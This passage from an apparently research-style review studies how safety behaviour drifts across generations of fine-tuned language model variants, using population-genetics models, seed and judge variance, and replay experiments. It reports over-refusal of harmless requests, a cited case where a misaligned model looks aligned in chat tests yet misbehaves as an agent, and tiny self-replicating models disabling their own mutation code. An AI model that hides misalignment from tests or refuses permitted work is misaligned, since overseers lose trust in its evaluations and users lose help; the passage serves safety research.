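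Two judges can also give different results because they measure different things. Llama Guard scores whether an answer is harmful, while the judge that comes with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, scores whether the model did what the user asked. Sensible safety advice in response to a question about poisons may count as compliant but not harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca, its harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while its compliance rose overall. A researcher could therefore have reported either a recovery or a continuing decline from the same answers, depending on the judge.

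The choice of prompts can reverse a result as well. After training on school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than its base model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on a set of prompts from BeaverTails. In the SafeTune experiments, the medical variant of Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but 22.1% of AdvBench requests. Averaging seven benchmarks makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but when two differ by 57 points, the average doesn't represent either very well.

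Nikkumbh and colleagues checked their classifier against human readers. For one of the three training runs, the classifier measured a rise of 14.1 points in unsafe Korean answers. Three native speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which model had written them, and their judgments implied rises of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points. One of the researchers, also reading blind, found no significant rise. The classifier therefore detected a real change but overstated it, since the outside readers' figures were roughly 40% to 75% of its own.

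If a judge makes the same errors on both models, they mostly cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other, but that did not happen here. The classifier also flagged 5.5 points more of the variant's Korean answers to harmless prompts than of the other model's, which suggests that it was reacting partly to a change in style. Subtracting this from the average rise of 12.7 points would leave 7.2. That correction is rough, because the harmless prompts resembled dangerous ones and nobody read the answers to them.

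Changing the judge would not have solved the problem, because the three alternatives agreed with the researchers' own labels on only 18, 20 and 22 of 30 Korean answers, compared with 24 for the classifier. When the team repeated the experiment on IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, the classifier measured a rise of 21.1 points in Korean, but only two of four human readers saw one. No comparable correction exists for the other audits, whose judges may err by different amounts or in the opposite direction.

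### Faults that the usual tests miss

A variant's score on a general safety benchmark can barely change while the variant gets worse at something its users care about. In another SafeTune experiment, a model trained on 1,035 loan decisions refused 87.5% of ordinary harmful requests, down from 91.5%. On prompts designed to elicit unlawful discrimination, its refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by sex, religion or another protected attribute rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The percentages for the discrimination prompts are all multiples of 1/24, so there were probably only 24 prompts. If so, the loss of refusals, which Seth and colleagues call a collapse, was a fall from two to none. The rise in biased answers, from 16 to 23, is stronger evidence that the model got worse.

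*Privacy Collapse* (2026) also reports that benign fine-tuning, for example on emotional support conversations, made models worse at respecting privacy in unrelated situations. The models still did well on standard safety and capability benchmarks.

The measured misalignment also depends on the format of the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which extra safety training on chat prompts made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests, although it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. It also cites an experiment by Dickson in which nine open models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, and the rate doubled when prompts asked for answers in a structured data format. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval trained Gemma3-4B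 on harmful data and measured a misalignment score of 70.7 on tests with images but 41.2 on text alone.

### How much results vary between runs

Two variants made from the same base, data and settings can still differ, because the random seed affects training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained each combination of two base models and two datasets five times and tested the variants on SORRY-Bench after every epoch. In the most extreme case, after four epochs on Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Part of that gap may come from randomness in how the model generated its answers during the test. Repeated tests of a single variant also gave different results, which generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for base models.

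Test settings add to the variation. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, made the Llama variants more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off, because a model's safety can depend on the mode even with the same weights.

A rough calculation shows how much this noise could matter for the SafeTune results, which come from one run per variant. When errors are independent of the true differences, the squares of the standard deviations add:

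observed spread² = true spread² + error².

A gap of nine points between the highest and lowest of five runs suggests an error of about 4 points. If the same error applied to the SafeTune variants, an observed spread of 18 points would imply a true spread of about 17.5. Noise of this size cannot explain why one model lost 64.5 points after fine-tuning on code while another lost 0.3, though it could easily explain why one Llama model lost 2.8 points after fine-tuning on maths and the other lost 5.6. The calculation covers only random error. A judge that consistently misscores one kind of variant will inflate the spread no matter how often the test is repeated.

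### Random updates of the same size

Nikkumbh and colleagues ran a control to test whether the size of a weight change alone could explain the loss of safety after fine-tuning. They built two random weight changes, each matching the size of one fine-tuning run's change in every module, and applied each separately to the original model. The random changes moved the flagged rate in Korean by +0.3 and −0.3 points, neither distinguishable from zero, compared with +14.1 points for the fine-tuning change.

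The damage therefore depended on the direction of the update, not just its size. This fits Springer and colleagues' argument that a random step almost entirely misses the few directions on which safety depends, though it does not test their fourth-power law. It is also evidence against treating fine-tuning as random noise in the weights. The control is small, with two random updates for one variant, and the same classifier scored the answers. But the classifier's known overstatement is too small to explain the contrast, since even the lowest of the outside readers' estimates for the real update was 6.0 points.

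Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones that Llama-3.2-1B had written itself, and then trained the model on those. Harmfulness ended up much lower than after training on the original answers, and only slightly above the base model's. The fine-tuning process itself therefore did little damage, and most of the increase in harmfulness came from training on answers that differed from what the model would have written.

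Nikkumbh and colleagues also scaled down the real update. At a quarter of its full strength, it raised the flagged rate by 4.0 points on average, about a third of the full effect, with no detected fall in the quality of ordinary answers. If the effect grew with the square of the distance moved, the rise would have been only 0.8 points. This comparison is loose because the square law concerns log probabilities, not flagged rates. The 4.0-point rise was also no longer detectable after the researchers subtracted the change on harmless prompts.

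### What one snapshot says about a rate

An audit that tests each variant once can measure drift per generation. Calculating drift per training step also requires the number of steps, which publishers often leave out. A single test cannot show how behaviour changed during the training run.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. Both of their 8-billion-parameter models ended up about as safe as they began, so a single test at the end would have shown almost no drift. Fraser and colleagues, however, found that harmfulness rose or stayed level over five epochs. The results may differ partly because the teams used different judges, since Fraser's team measured compliance and Vishnubhotla's mainly measured harmful content.

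A rate per month is harder to obtain. The weights in a published file do not change, so testing the same file a month later should give the same violation rate, apart from noise. A deployed variant's behaviour can still change if its operator edits the standing instructions, alters the sampling settings or replaces the weights. But in a population of published variants, most change over time must come from new variants, withdrawals and users switching between variants. The audits above do not measure this change, because they compare variants only with their bases. Seth and colleagues leave open whether their repairs would last through repeated fine-tuning or long deployment.

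Suppose publishers released the 1,000 variants in the running example at a rate of 100 a month over the past ten months, and an audit finds that 20 have drifted. Publishers may have released two drifted variants every month, or all 20 may be among the newest 100, in which case the share of new variants that have drifted has jumped from zero to 20%. An auditor could use release dates to tell which happened, but not to tell how many drifted variants publishers had already withdrawn. Newer variants may also descend from newer base models, which start with different violation rates, so the auditor has to compare each variant with its own parent. To measure a monthly rate, an auditor would have to run the same test every month on the new variants and their parents, and record which variants publishers withdraw.

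## How drift builds up over repeated fine-tuning when nothing selects against it

People often fine-tune a model that someone else has already fine-tuned, so a variant can accumulate changes from several rounds of training. If nobody tests a variant before building on it, harmful changes are passed on as easily as harmless ones. How fast the violation rate then changes depends mainly on whether the different rounds shift behaviour in the same direction.

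### Random changes and consistent bias

Suppose each round of fine-tuning changes a variant's violation rate by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation s, independently of earlier rounds. The variances of independent changes add, so after n rounds the total change has a standard deviation of s√n, while the average violation rate across variants stays the same. If each round also adds a constant bias b, the average shifts by bn.

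In the running example, 1,000 variants start at a violation rate of 1%, and the operator tolerates rates up to 2%. In the table, each variant has a separate lineage, and its rate changes randomly each generation, following a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points. The last two columns add a bias of 0.25 percentage points per generation.

| Generations | Standard deviation | Variants above 2%, no bias | Mean with bias | Variants above 2%, with bias |
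|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 points | 0 | 1.25% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.35 points | 2 | 1.50% | 79 |
| 3 | 0.43 points | 10 | 1.75% | 282 |
| 4 | 0.50 points | 23 | 2.00% | 500 |

The accumulated bias equals the random spread after (s/b)² generations, where b is the average change per generation and s is the standard deviation of those changes. If b were one tenth of s, this would take 100 generations, and even the deepest trees on Hugging Face have only about 40. The measured bias is much larger. Refusal rates in the SafeTune experiments fell by 23.5 points on average with a standard deviation of 18, so the bias matches the random spread after about 0.6 generations, within the first round.

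The square-root rule applies to lineages that separated at the base model. If all 1,000 fourth-generation variants descend from one third-generation model, they differ from each other by only one round of random change, or 0.25 points. But they all inherit that model's drift from the first three rounds, typically about 0.43 points in either direction. A population's average can therefore move even when the changes are unbiased, if most of the variants share a recent ancestor.

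### The Wright–Fisher model

Geneticists use the Wright–Fisher model to describe chance changes in a population. Each member of a new generation copies a parent picked at random from the previous one, so its chance of having a trait equals the trait's frequency in the parents' generation. *Statistical field theory for dialectology* (2025) describes this random copying as a common assumption in genetics and in models of language change.

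If a trait has frequency p in a population of M members, the number of carriers in the next generation is distributed like the number of heads in M tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The trait's frequency in that generation has mean p and variance p(1−p)/M, and the chance that the trait disappears in one generation is (1−p)^M. If 20 of 1,000 variants have drifted, the next generation will have 20 drifted variants on average, with a standard deviation of about four. If only one of the 1,000 has drifted, it has a 37% chance of leaving no copies.

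In the long run, every trait either disappears or takes over the whole population. The expected number of carriers stays at the initial 20 drifted variants, so 1,000 times the chance of a takeover must equal 20. The trait therefore has a 2% chance of taking over and a 98% chance of disappearing. A rare trait that does take over a population of 1,000 needs about 2,000 generations on average.

Chance changes how common a fault is much faster when only a few variants are fine-tuned further, as in IBM's Granite family. Suppose fifteen of the 1,000 variants, chosen at random, become the parents of equal shares of the next generation. There is a 74% chance (0.98^15) that none of the fifteen has the fault, and it disappears. Otherwise, at least one fifteenth of the next generation inherits it, more than triple the previous 2%. This calculation assumes that fine-tuning neither causes nor repairs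 the fault, which the experiments in earlier sections contradict.

### When models learn from earlier models' text

A trait can also pass between generations through text. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyses a loop in which a model learns from a body of text, writes new text to replace some or all of it, and then learns from the result. In the simplest version, the model learns only how often each word occurs. Riis proves that when the model replaces all of the text, the word frequencies follow the Wright–Fisher model exactly. If a word makes up a share p of the text and the model writes M new words, the chance that the word disappears is (1−p)^M. When M is 100,000, a word that occurs once in 100,000 words has a 37% chance of disappearing in one generation, while a word that makes up 1% of the text is almost certain to survive.

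Replacing only part of the text each time delays the loss of a word but doesn't change the probability that it is eventually lost. If the model replaces a random quarter of the text each generation, the variance per generation is about 44% of what it would be if the model replaced all of it. A word that starts in k of M positions still eventually disappears with probability 1−k/M.

Riis also ran the loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, with a model that predicts each word from the previous two. After 12 generations of full replacement, 41% to 47% of the original vocabulary survived, but only 17% to 21% of the distinct three-word sequences did. When the model replaced half the text each time, at least 81% of the vocabulary survived. The theorem suggests a much smaller improvement, since replacing a random half should reduce the variance by only a quarter.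 Perhaps the experiment kept mostly the same passages each time, which would have preserved the rare words in them.

The outcome also depends on which text gets published. Riis considers models that look a few words ahead and favour words with acceptable continuations. If all their output is published, the text converges to a state in which looking ahead no longer helps, because a model with a shorter memory would write the same text. Publication that rewards quality, correctness or novelty can preserve deeper structure indefinitely, provided that meeting the standard requires something a short-memory model cannot produce. In a matched simulation over 40 generations, the extra structure shrank almost to zero when all output was published and settled at a positive level when publication was selective.

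These models are n-gram models, which are tables of how often each word follows the previous few. Without some correction, an n-gram model gives zero probability to a word it has not seen, whereas a fine-tuned variant starts from its parent's weights and may keep a behaviour that never appears in its new training data. Riis does not claim that modern language models obey the same equations.

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift with small neural networks trained on their parents' output. Two text generators lost variety more slowly than Wright–Fisher predicts because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image generator lost variety faster because it favoured common images, and it went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. Gilestro therefore describes a real learner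 as Wright–Fisher sampling plus a bias that depends on the type of network.

Adding real data to each generation limits the loss of diversity, which Gilestro measures as the chance that two random samples differ. If each generation trains only on n samples from its parent, diversity is multiplied by 1−1/n per generation. If each generation also trains on m real samples, and m is much smaller than n, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m+1) of the real data's level. That level depends on the number of real samples, not their share of the training data. One real sample per generation preserves about two thirds of the diversity, and ten preserve about 95%.

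Keeping one particular rare item takes far more data. An item that occurs once in 10,000 real samples has only a 63% chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000. Real data also protected only the topics it covered. In one simulation, a fixed amount of real data kept about half of one topic's rare items when all of it went to that topic, but 7% when it was spread over ten topics. By this reasoning, general good-quality examples would do little to preserve a rarely needed refusal.

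### Safety over several rounds of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the same model several times in a row can show whether changes in safety are random or directional. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects one after another, with 5,000 examples per subject and three passes through each set. Its safety score averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of social bias, so higher is better. The table gives the average of five runs with different random seeds.

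| After training on | Plain LoRA | With 10% safety data | With SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base) | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

With plain LoRA, the mean score fell by 66.5 points over five generations, an average of 13.3 per generation. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.9 points after the first generation and 2.4 after the fifth, less than the 4.2 that independent random changes would have produced. Almost all of the movement was therefore a decline shared by the seeds.

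The column for 10% safety data shows how directional drift differs from sampling loss. In Gilestro's model, a constant supply of real examples keeps diversity stable. Here, a constant supply of safety examples slowed the fall to 8.1 points per generation but did not stop it within five generations. The SafeAnchor method slowed it further, to about 2 points per generation. It estimates which directions in the adapter's weights matter for safety, removes most of the training update in those directions, and briefly retrains the model if its safety test score drops too far after a stage.

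The drops are large enough to warrant some caution. The score averages three measures, so for it to fall from 91.4 to 24.9, truthfulness and lack of bias must have fallen steeply along with refusals. That would be a surprisingly large effect from training on law and finance. Guo, Wu and Yiu also give 91.4 as the base model's refusal rate on a separate set of prompts, so it is not entirely clear what the score measures.

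In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) used a more direct measure, the share of 240 harmful requests that a model answered. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks (code completion, summaries of German news and science questions) in all six possible orders. Each task appears twice at each stage, so averaging over the orders separates the effect of the stage from that of the task.

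| Model | Base | After one task | After two | After three | Range after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% | 57.9–76.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% | 19.6–52.1% |

The violation rate ended above the base model's in every order, so these changes also tend in one direction. Most of the damage came in the first generation, though, and Mistral's average fell slightly in the third. Multiplying the first generation's drift by three would predict a violation rate of 89% for Mistral and 58% for Llama, far above the actual averages. But in the SafeAnchor experiment, the second and third falls were larger than the first. Those falls come from a single order of subjects, so the later subjects may have been more harmful. Together, the two experiments do not support any one rule for extrapolating from one generation to many.

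The two experiments also differ in how much the order of training mattered. In the SafeAnchor experiment, the six orders of medicine, law and code ended with scores between 40.5 and 44.9. In the other experiment, training on science questions raised Llama's violation rate only to 10.4% when they came first, but the rate averaged 47.7% when they came last. In one order, training on code at the end lowered Mistral's rate from 72.9% to 57.9%. Three repeats of one order with different seeds had standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.5 points, compared with 7.4 and 12.2 across the six orders. Two lineages trained on the same tasks can therefore end up with very different violation rates because of the order, so a large spread between variants doesn't necessarily mean the changes were random.

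Fine-tuning can cause this damage even when the tasks are all of one kind. Three successive rounds on code alone raised the violation rate by 17.5 percentage points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. The base model matters more than task variety. Gemma-2-9B's violation rate rose from 2.1% to an average of only 8.5% after the same three tasks.

### The cost of replay

Replay means mixing a fixed set of earlier or specially chosen examples into each new round of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 examples to the 5,000 for each task: 350 harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 harmless requests that resembled attacks, paired with helpful answers. They compared training on these responses with distillation, which trains the model to reproduce the base model's word scores on the same examples. They also measured over-refusal, the share of harmless but dangerous-looking requests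 that a model refuses. The table gives averages over three of the orders.

| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay with supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
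| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on supplied answers nearly eliminated Mistral's harmful answers, but the model then refused two thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Distillation mostly kept each base model's behaviour, including its faults. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones. Scores on the three training tasks were similar with and without replay, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the over-refusal.

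Without replay, both models became more willing to answer requests, whether harmful or harmless. Llama answered many more harmful requests, but its over-refusal of harmless ones fell from 72.4% to 11.1%. The same change therefore moved it away from the norm of refusing harmful requests and closer to the norm of answering harmless ones. All these rates come from automatic judges, and nobody checked the judges against human readers.

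The experiment also tested whether a model stays safe if its internal representation of refusal stays the same. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. After distillation, Mistral's refusal direction had a similarity of 0.976 to the original (1 would mean no change), yet the model answered 46.7% of harmful requests. After replay with supplied answers, the similarity was 0.718 and the model answered 1.0% of them. Without replay, the similarity was 0.737 but the model answered 69.6%. The amount of rotation therefore did not reliably indicate whether behaviour had improved or worsened.

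### A population that learns from its own text

In the experiments so far, each model learned from data that people had chosen. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, studied eight small open models that learned from each other. In each generation, every model wrote continuations of short prompts. The researchers mixed these into a pool of 2,100 texts and fine-tuned every model on the pool, starting again from its original weights, so only text passed from one generation to the next.

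The models drifted together. When all eight supplied equal shares, the rate of common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words over five generations. Liu and Han also used a separate language model to measure distances between the models' average texts. The average model moved 83 units from its starting point, while two runs with different random seeds ended 0.8 units apart. These units grow with the square of ordinary distance, so in ordinary distance the shared movement was about ten times the difference due to chance.

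The direction came from a software setting that made words less likely once they had already appeared in the text a model was writing. This penalty fell most on function words because sentences repeat them most. Without it, the models' use of function words rose with each generation instead of falling. A shared setting can therefore make a whole population of models drift the same way without anyone intending it or selecting for it. This kind of mechanism would make siblings change alike, the pattern that Laufer and colleagues found in model metadata.

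Liu and Han then increased the share of text written by Microsoft's Phi-2, the model whose text differed most from the others'. The population changed more slowly as a result, but no share of Phi-2 text brought the other models closer to Phi-2 than equal shares did. With Phi-2 at 90% of the pool, the population was 2.7 and 2.5 generations behind the equal-share population after five generations in the two runs. With Phi-2 at half, it was 0.75 and 1.3 generations behind. Liu and Han calculated these delays by finding the point nearest to each model on the path it had followed in the equal-share run.

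The likely reason is that Phi-2 changed slowly, so it kept adding text typical of an earlier generation to the pool. The population's drift did not slow when Qwen3-1.7B supplied half the pool. Human text also reduced drift. When it made up half of a pool in which Phi-2 supplied more text than any other model, drift over five generations fell by 42%. The amount of drift over five generations therefore depends on what supplies the training text.

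The experiment measured writing style, not violations of a norm. Each generation also restarted from the original weights, so influence could not build up in the models themselves. Liu and Han suggest that a dominant supplier might pull the others towards it if each generation continued from the last one's weights, as real lineages do.

### Selected and unselected traits in the same lineage

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built tiny models that reproduce. Each model writes out a string, the "genome", which contains a program for training its offspring and also serves as the offspring's training text. The model samples each character at random from its predictions, so it sometimes makes copying errors, which its offspring inherit.

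In one lineage, the string included a table of 64 letters that controlled a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. At each step, Hintze tested the offspring's tables and continued with the best-scoring offspring that could reproduce. The score rose from 47.5%, about what a random table achieves, to 100% after 107 steps. Nothing in this lineage rewarded training that used fewer resources, and a mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed for training in most of the models tested. At step 97, a mutation damaged the code that varied the table.

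Two other lineages carried material that earned no reward for its content. In one, 26 of 100 lines of facts had mutated after 300 steps, a rate of about one mutation per thousand lines per step. The model still answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly, since many errors affected only the wording of a question. In the other, a story gradually lost words, its title and part of its meaning. Selection contributed to this loss, because Hintze selected the lineage for efficient copying as well as accuracy, and two deletions that shortened the story from 2,141 to 1,282 characters made copying more efficient. Selection for one trait can thus push another, apparently unselected trait in a particular direction.

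Models that copied and mutated their own weights did much worse. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, and average scores on the same game rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. At the highest rate, most populations died out because mutations broke the copying program faster than selection could remove them. Twelve other populations stopped changing after their models independently disabled the line of code that caused mutations.

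The lineages that passed down the table, the facts and the story were each run only once, using models with far fewer weights than any practical language model, so their speed of drift is weak evidence of how fast fine-tuned variants drift. Hintze did not test the form of reproduction closest to real lineages, in which a model's weights are copied exactly and the copy is then fine-tuned on new data.

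## How weak or late correction lets a population move

Selection can counteract the drift that fine-tuning causes. If people stop building on the variants that break a norm most often, each new generation starts from parents that break it less often than the previous generation's average. The population still moves if the next round of fine-tuning raises the mean violation rate by more than selection lowered it, or if selection comes too late.

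### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who later turned to evolutionary theory, combined the two effects in a single equation in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it in a few lines. Let z be a variant's violation rate. Let w be its relative reproduction, meaning the number of next-generation models that people make from it, divided by the average number per variant, so that w averages 1. Let Δz be the difference between the average rate of its children and its own rate. A variant with twice as many children counts twice in the next generation's mean, so that mean is E(w(z + Δz)), where E stands for the average over all current variants. Subtracting the current mean gives

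change in mean = E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz).

Because w averages 1, E(z) equals E(w)E(z), and E(wz) − E(w)E(z) is the definition of a covariance. Therefore

change in mean = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The first term is selection, which is negative when variants with high violation rates have fewer children. The second term is the average change that copying introduces, weighted by each parent's number of children.

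In the running example, 980 variants have a violation rate of 1% and 20 have a rate of 3%, so the mean is 1.04%. Suppose developers build on a drifted variant half as often as on a normal one, and each round of fine-tuning adds 0.2 percentage points. Then w is about 1.01 for a normal variant and 0.505 for a drifted one, and the covariance is

0.98 × 1.01 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.505 × 3 − 1.04 ≈ −0.02 points.

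Fine-tuning adds 0.2 points to the mean and developers' avoidance of drifted variants removes only 0.02, so the mean rises by 0.18 points, to 1.22%. Developers avoid drifted variants quite strongly here, but these variants are too rare for that to change the mean much.

The covariance also equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line of reproduction against violation rate, multiplied by the variance of the violation rates. In the example, the slope is about −0.25 per point and the variance is about 0.078. Selection therefore occurs only if variants differ in violation rate and that difference is linked to how many children they have. Gardner points out that the result is exact even if the straight line fits badly.

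Van Veelen and colleagues objected that the Price equation is correct but empty, like a footballer's promise to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner agrees that it is an identity and predicts nothing by itself, but defends it as a general definition of selection. Forecasting a drift rate therefore requires further assumptions about how reproduction depends on behaviour and how much change fine-tuning adds.

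### How accurate a score must be to hold the mean

Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.2 points to the mean violation rate in each generation, and the variants' rates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each generation, maintainers score every variant, drop the worst-scoring 20% and build equally on the rest. The score is imperfect and has a correlation of ρ with the true violation rate.

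*Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* gives plant breeders' formula for this kind of selection as R = kσρ. R is the change in the mean, σ is the standard deviation of the trait, and k is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off divided by the share kept. Dropping the worst 20% puts the cut-off 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, where the curve's height is 0.28. So k = 0.28/0.8 = 0.35, and selection removes 0.35ρ points per generation.

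The mean stays level if 0.35ρ = 0.2, so ρ must be about 0.57. A score with that correlation accounts for only about a third of the variance in true behaviour, so the test need not be very good. But if ρ is 0.3, selection removes about 0.1 points and the mean still rises by 0.1 points per generation, roughly half as fast as with no correction. If ρ is negative, selection adds to the drift.

The share of variants that maintainers drop matters as much as the accuracy of the score.

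| Share dropped per generation | Removed with a perfect score | ρ needed to offset 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 points | Impossible |
| 10% | 0.195 points | Impossible |
| 20% | 0.35 points | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.80 points | 0.25 |
| 80% | 1.40 points | 0.14 |

A platform that removes only the worst tenth cannot hold the mean in this example, even with a perfect test.

The calculation assumes that violation rates are normally distributed with a mean well above zero, say 5%, since the standard deviation is 1 point and a rate cannot be negative. Real populations may instead have many similar variants and a few very bad ones, which makes selection more effective than the formula predicts. In the running example, using a perfect score to drop the 20 drifted variants would lower the mean by 0.04 points, about three times what the formula gives for a normal distribution with the same standard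 deviation.

The example also assumes a constant spread, although dropping the worst variants narrows it. When ρ is 0.57, the standard deviation falls from 1 point to about 0.93. To restore it, fine-tuning must add random variation with a standard deviation of about 0.37 points as well as the steady 0.2. If fine-tuning adds less variation than that, the variants become more alike and selection weakens over time, while adding more strengthens selection.

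In the SafeTune experiments, one round of benign fine-tuning lowered refusal rates by an average of 1.3 standard deviations, a bias far larger than 0.2. To offset that in every generation, maintainers who kept only the best fifth of variants would need a score with a correlation of 0.93. That figure comes from a single generation of sixteen variants, and later rounds may do less harm, as they did in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment. Still, it suggests that moderate selection would be too weak to hold refusal rates steady if each round did as much damage as the first.

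A noisy score lowers ρ even if the grader never makes a mistake. If violation rates across variants have a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, grading 100 outputs per variant gives a ρ of about 0.42, and reaching 0.57 takes about 230. The operator in the running example, who can grade ten outputs per variant per day, would need 23 days to grade that many, so a more accurate score also delays correction.

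### Parents whose children stay good

A score describes the parent model, but the next generation's behaviour also depends on how well the parent withstands further fine-tuning. Harris (2026) addresses this problem in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. He first derives the Price equation for a population of organisms, whose mean fitness, or reproductive success, can fall only if copying introduces changes. Mean fitness can also fall in his model of AI systems that design their successors, where people decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive.

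Harris illustrates the biological case with a model called "survival of the flattest". Fitness forms a bell-shaped peak over the space of possible designs, and each child lands a random distance from its parent, so on a narrow peak many children land where fitness is low. If the typical distance equals the width of the peak and designs vary in only one dimension, Harris's formula gives a long-run growth rate of 62% of the maximum. A second peak 80% as high but about three times as wide would support 68% of the first peak's maximum, so its lineage would eventually outnumber the first.

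The random changes in that model are equally likely to go in either direction. Harris considers this unrealistic for AI systems that design their successors, and it is also unrealistic for benign fine-tuning. But base models differ in how well they withstand further training, as Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B did in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment. Maintainers who want the variants later fine-tuned from a candidate to behave well could therefore fine-tune each candidate briefly before scoring it.

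### Rare faults and small populations

Geneticists also apply the balance between selection and copying errors to a fault that a variant either has or lacks. If each copy of a normal parent acquires the fault with probability μ, faulty parents have a fraction s fewer children, and copying never repairs the fault, the share of faulty variants settles at μ/s. Frank (2011) derives this standard result from the Price equation in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*.

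Suppose 1% of the children of normal variants drift in each generation, and a drifted variant has half as many children as a normal one. The drifted share settles at 0.01/0.5, or 2%, which is the 20 variants in the running example. If developers barely notice the fault and drifted variants have only 4% fewer children, the share settles at 25%. If they have at most 1% fewer, the fault eventually spreads to the whole population.

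Frank also shows that the balance between new cases and selection changes as the fault spreads. When one variant in a thousand has drifted and s is 0.5, new cases arise about twenty times as fast as selection removes old ones, so the share of faulty variants rises until the two rates match. A low share early on is therefore weak evidence that selection is working.

These results assume a large population. In a small one, a faulty variant may have many descendants by luck. If w counts the children a variant actually had, that luck becomes part of the selection term. To separate selection from chance, Gardner recommends defining fitness as the expected number of children.

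Selection and chance both change how common a fault is, and the faster of the two dominates. Selection against a fault with disadvantage s takes roughly 1/s generations to change its frequency substantially. Random copying in the Wright–Fisher model takes roughly M generations, where M is the number of parents. Chance therefore dominates when M is smaller than about 1/s.

M counts only the variants that people build on, which can be far fewer than the variants that exist. If each generation has fifteen parents and a faulty parent has 5% fewer children, M × s is 0.75. A fault that starts in one of the fifteen then has about a 3% chance of taking over the population, compared with 7% if faulty parents had as many children as the others. With 1,000 parents and the same 5% disadvantage, M × s is 50 and the fault almost never takes over. Concentrating on a few popular parents further reduces the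 effect of a weak safety signal, but testing those parents thoroughly would protect most of the next generation.

### What delay costs

The simplest effect of delay is added drift, equal to the drift rate multiplied by the length of the delay. If the population's mean violation rate rises by 0.2 points per month and correction takes effect after three months, the rate rises by 0.6 points before then.

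Correction can also happen too rarely. Frank notes that when a lineage is copied more times per round of selection, copying errors have more effect relative to selection. He cites male germ cells, which divide more often per generation than female ones and appear to have a higher mutation rate in several animal species. In the earlier example, maintainers who drop variants only after every second generation have to remove 0.4 points each time, which is more than the 0.35 points they could remove with a perfect score, unless the spread grows between rounds.

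For the same reason, plant breeders divide the gain from selection by the length of the breeding cycle. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* lists shorter cycles, better trials and stricter selection as ways to speed up improvement. For a population of variants, halving the time between rounds of selection has the same effect on the monthly correction as doubling ρ, all else equal.

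Delay in reporting a fault does more harm when people build on the faulty model in the meantime. If the number of models with the fault doubles at regular intervals, one faulty model leads to 2^(delay/doubling time) faulty models, including the original. With a doubling time of four weeks, there are about six after ten weeks and 32 after twenty. Reporting the fault after ten weeks instead of twenty would leave over 80% fewer models to repair.

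Steady doubling is a pessimistic assumption for most models. At the rate Hugging Face reported, Qwen's derivatives would take about two years to double in number, and most family trees on the platform are shallow. The formula better suits a popular new variant in its first weeks, when many people may build on it at once.

Late correction can also overshoot. Suppose a model refuses 2 percentage points fewer requests than its makers intend, and in each generation they correct half the error they measure. With current measurements, the error halves each generation. If the measurements are two generations old, the makers keep correcting an error they have already fixed.

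| Generation | Error with current measurements | Error with measurements two generations old |
|---|---|---|
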